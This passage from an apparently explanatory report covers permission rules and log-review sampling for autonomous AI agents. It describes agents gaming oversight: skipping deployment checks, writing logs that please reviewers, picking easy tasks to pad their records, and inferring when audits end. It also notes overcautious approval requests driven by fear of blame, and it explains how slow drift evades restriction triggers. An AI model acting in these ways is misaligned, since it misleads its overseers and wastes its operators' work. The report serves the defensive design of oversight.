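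The ledger would penalise unlucky failures, and an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. The scores for reasoning could reward explanations that merely look sound. Tomašev and colleagues also want a way to dispute a verdict, and they would correct an agent's reputation if an error was found later. Both ideas would improve the company's rule. For example, the team that runs the agent could have a week to appeal a demotion to another reviewer.

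*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* relies mainly on evidence about conduct and current conditions. A bad result can be part of that evidence, but it doesn't lower the agent's permissions by itself. The proposed system separates holds from verdicts better than the other two designs do, because it can restrict an agent when the market changes without finding the agent at fault. It also lets overseers disagree. In one example, the developers replace a trading agent's model with a less thoroughly tested one. One trader's policy bans all orders, while another's allows practice trades that a person confirms.

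The system works only if someone has recorded what each piece of evidence depends on. If a deployment agent's test results depend on light traffic and nobody recorded that, heavy traffic won't trigger a review. According to the paper, finding missing dependencies and unknown changes is still a research problem.

### Why a fast restriction can miss a slow decline

Restricting quickly and restoring slowly sounds like the cautious choice. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule of this kind and found that it depends on how suddenly the agent gets worse. Their rule combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into a score:

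score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six permission levels. At each interval, the rule works like this:

1. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the last interval, cut the agent's permissions at once to the level that the new score supports.
2. Otherwise, if the score has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three intervals in a row, raise the agent by one level.
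3. Otherwise, change nothing.

They compared it with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move an agent in either direction. In each of 100 simulated runs, the agent's condition worsened during a period of 20 intervals. The table shows for how many of those 20 intervals, on average, the agent had more permissions than its score supported:

| How the decline happened | Restrict at once, restore slowly | Symmetric rule | Never change permissions |
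|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

The first rule responds to how fast the score falls, regardless of how low it gets. A drop of about 0.31 in one step easily passed the 0.10 trigger. Spread over ten intervals, the same drop was about 0.03 per interval, so the trigger never fired and the third step left the agent's permissions unchanged. Under a gradual decline, the rule did about as badly as never restricting the agent. The figures are lower for the slowest decline only because the score took longer to fall below the agent's level.

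The symmetric rule compares the score with a fixed threshold. It responds slowly because it requires three low readings, but it responds no matter how gradually the score falls.

The simulation used invented signals and one set of random runs, with no real agent and no concrete permissions. It also measured excess permissions against the same score that the rule uses. The gaps may therefore be much larger or smaller in practice. But the blind spot follows from the rule's steps, so any rule that reacts only to sudden drops will have it.

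A deployment agent could drift in this way if the share of deployments in which it skipped the checks rose by two percentage points each week. No single week would look alarming, but after 25 weeks it would be skipping them half the time. Tomašev and colleagues' automatic revocation could miss this drift if it is triggered only by a sudden drop in reputation. They also suggest damping changes in reputation so that one failure doesn't set off a chain of reactions, but damping would make a sudden drop even less likely. AWS's tiers have fixed lower limits, which a slow decline would eventually cross.

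Shihab and colleagues suggest using both an immediate restriction after a sharp drop and a second trigger at a fixed level, though they haven't tested this. The company's rule does the same. It imposes a hold after an unexplained outage or when the number of warnings reaches a fixed limit.

The rule also lets an agent's history outweigh its present condition. In an earlier analysis, two agents in identical condition could end up three levels apart because they had started at different levels. AWS's five-point margin has a milder version of this effect. An agent that falls to 93 points stays autonomous, while one that climbs to 93 stays in the trusted tier. Some gap like this is needed to keep agents from switching back and forth between tiers, but a company should review any gap that lasts for months.

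### Reviewing deployments that went well

A careless agent's deployments usually succeed, so a company that reads logs only after outages will see little of how the agent works. In *Soei*, people audit a sample of an agent's work at the second-highest level of autonomy.

Suppose the company gives each deployment a 10% chance of review, and a careless agent always skips the checks. If reviewers never miss this, the chance of catching the agent within 20 deployments is

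1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Suppose they also wrongly flag 3.6% of sound deployments, the upper limit in Mohammadi's test. The chance of flagging a careful agent at least once is then

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.036)^20 ≈ 0.07

The next table compares this with demoting agents after any outage, adds two other ways of choosing what to review, and repeats the sums for a reviewer with the cautious error rates, who catches half of the bad decisions and wrongly flags a tenth of the good ones:

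| What the company does | Careless agents caught, if review never misses | Careful agents flagged, at 3.6% false alarms | Careless agents caught, cautious rates | Careful agents flagged, cautious rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotes after any outage, without review | 71% | 33% | 71% | 33% |
| Reviews only outages | 71% | 1% | 46% | 4% |
| Reviews a random 10% of deployments | 88% | 7% | 64% | 18% |
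| Reviews every outage and a random 10% of the rest | 96% | 8% | 80% | 21% |

With a mediocre reviewer, random sampling alone catches fewer careless agents than demoting after any outage. Reviewing both outages and a random sample catches more careless agents and wrongly flags fewer careful ones. In the first row, a wrongly flagged agent loses its permissions, while in the other rows a person spends ten minutes reading a log.

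The share of careless agents caught also depends on how accurate the reviewer is and how often an agent skips the checks. Mohammadi's step-checking reviewer caught 77% of the planted faults that left the outcome intact, which are the ones that produce lucky successes. At that rate, reviewing a 10% sample would catch 80% of careless agents. With the same sample, a perfect reviewer would catch an agent that skips the checks half the time in 64% of cases, and one that skips them once in ten deployments in 18%.

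Which faults a reviewer misses can matter as much as how many. A reviewer who misses half of all faults at random has another chance to catch a careless agent with each log, and catches 64% of them. If the reviewer always misses the same half of the possible faults, and each careless agent has one kind of fault, the reviewer catches only 44%, and reading more logs could never raise that above 50%. Using two different reviewers would help more than doubling the number of logs read.

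The company can catch skipped checks more often, without doing more reviews on average, if it reviews exactly two deployments from every 20 instead of giving each an independent 10% chance of review. Independent chances leave a 12% risk that nobody reviews any of the 20. If an agent skips the checks in ten of the 20, reviewing exactly two raises the chance of discovery from 65% to 76%. The company should pick the two at random after the batch is complete, so that an agent can't work out that the reviews are over.

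People need about eight hours to read a 10% sample of 500 deployments. Because the rule checker looks for skipped checks, they can concentrate on faults that nobody has thought to define, such as the agent ignoring a warning in a file it had opened.

### Signs that the rule is failing

| Sign | What may be happening | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Error reports fall | People or agents are hiding errors | Reports with the outages that monitoring software detects |
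| The agent asks for approval more often | It expects blame for any outage | Requests on changes of the same difficulty, before and after the rule took effect |
| Demotions follow harm and not review scores | The managers have outcome bias | Demotions after outages and after clean deployments with the same first score |
| Review scores rise but outages don't fall | The agent is writing logs that please reviewers | Its written claims with what the tools recorded |
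| Reviewers find almost nothing wrong | The agent has improved, or the reviewers have stopped looking | How many planted faults the reviewers catch |
| Holds outlast their deadlines | Nobody is responsible for ending them | The start date of each hold with the date of its review |

Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation. Error reports may fall because there are fewer errors, so the company needs an error count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Weber and Taneja raise the same problem with low correction rates, and recommend planting occasional errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. AWS plants test cases to check the agent, and a company needs both kinds of test.

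An increase in requests for approval is easy to overlook because it never causes an incident. If a careful agent starts asking for approval on 30% of its ordinary deployments, the company loses an average of 0.45 units per deployment. At ten deployments a week, that is about 234 units a year, more than the company would lose from two outages.

Suppose a company is checking whether its demotions follow harm, and 20 of the 60 decisions that received low first scores led to outages. If the company restricted the agent after 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 40, its managers are probably responding to the outages. A few of the outages may have revealed faults that the first scores missed, but these are unlikely to explain a difference between 75% and 10%.

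Before any agent loses permissions under the new rule, the company can check its managers for this bias with the same two-ending test it gives its AI reviewer. Different managers apply the rule to each version of 20 old cases. Holds may reasonably differ between the two endings, but if demotions differ too, the managers are still applying an outcome rule.
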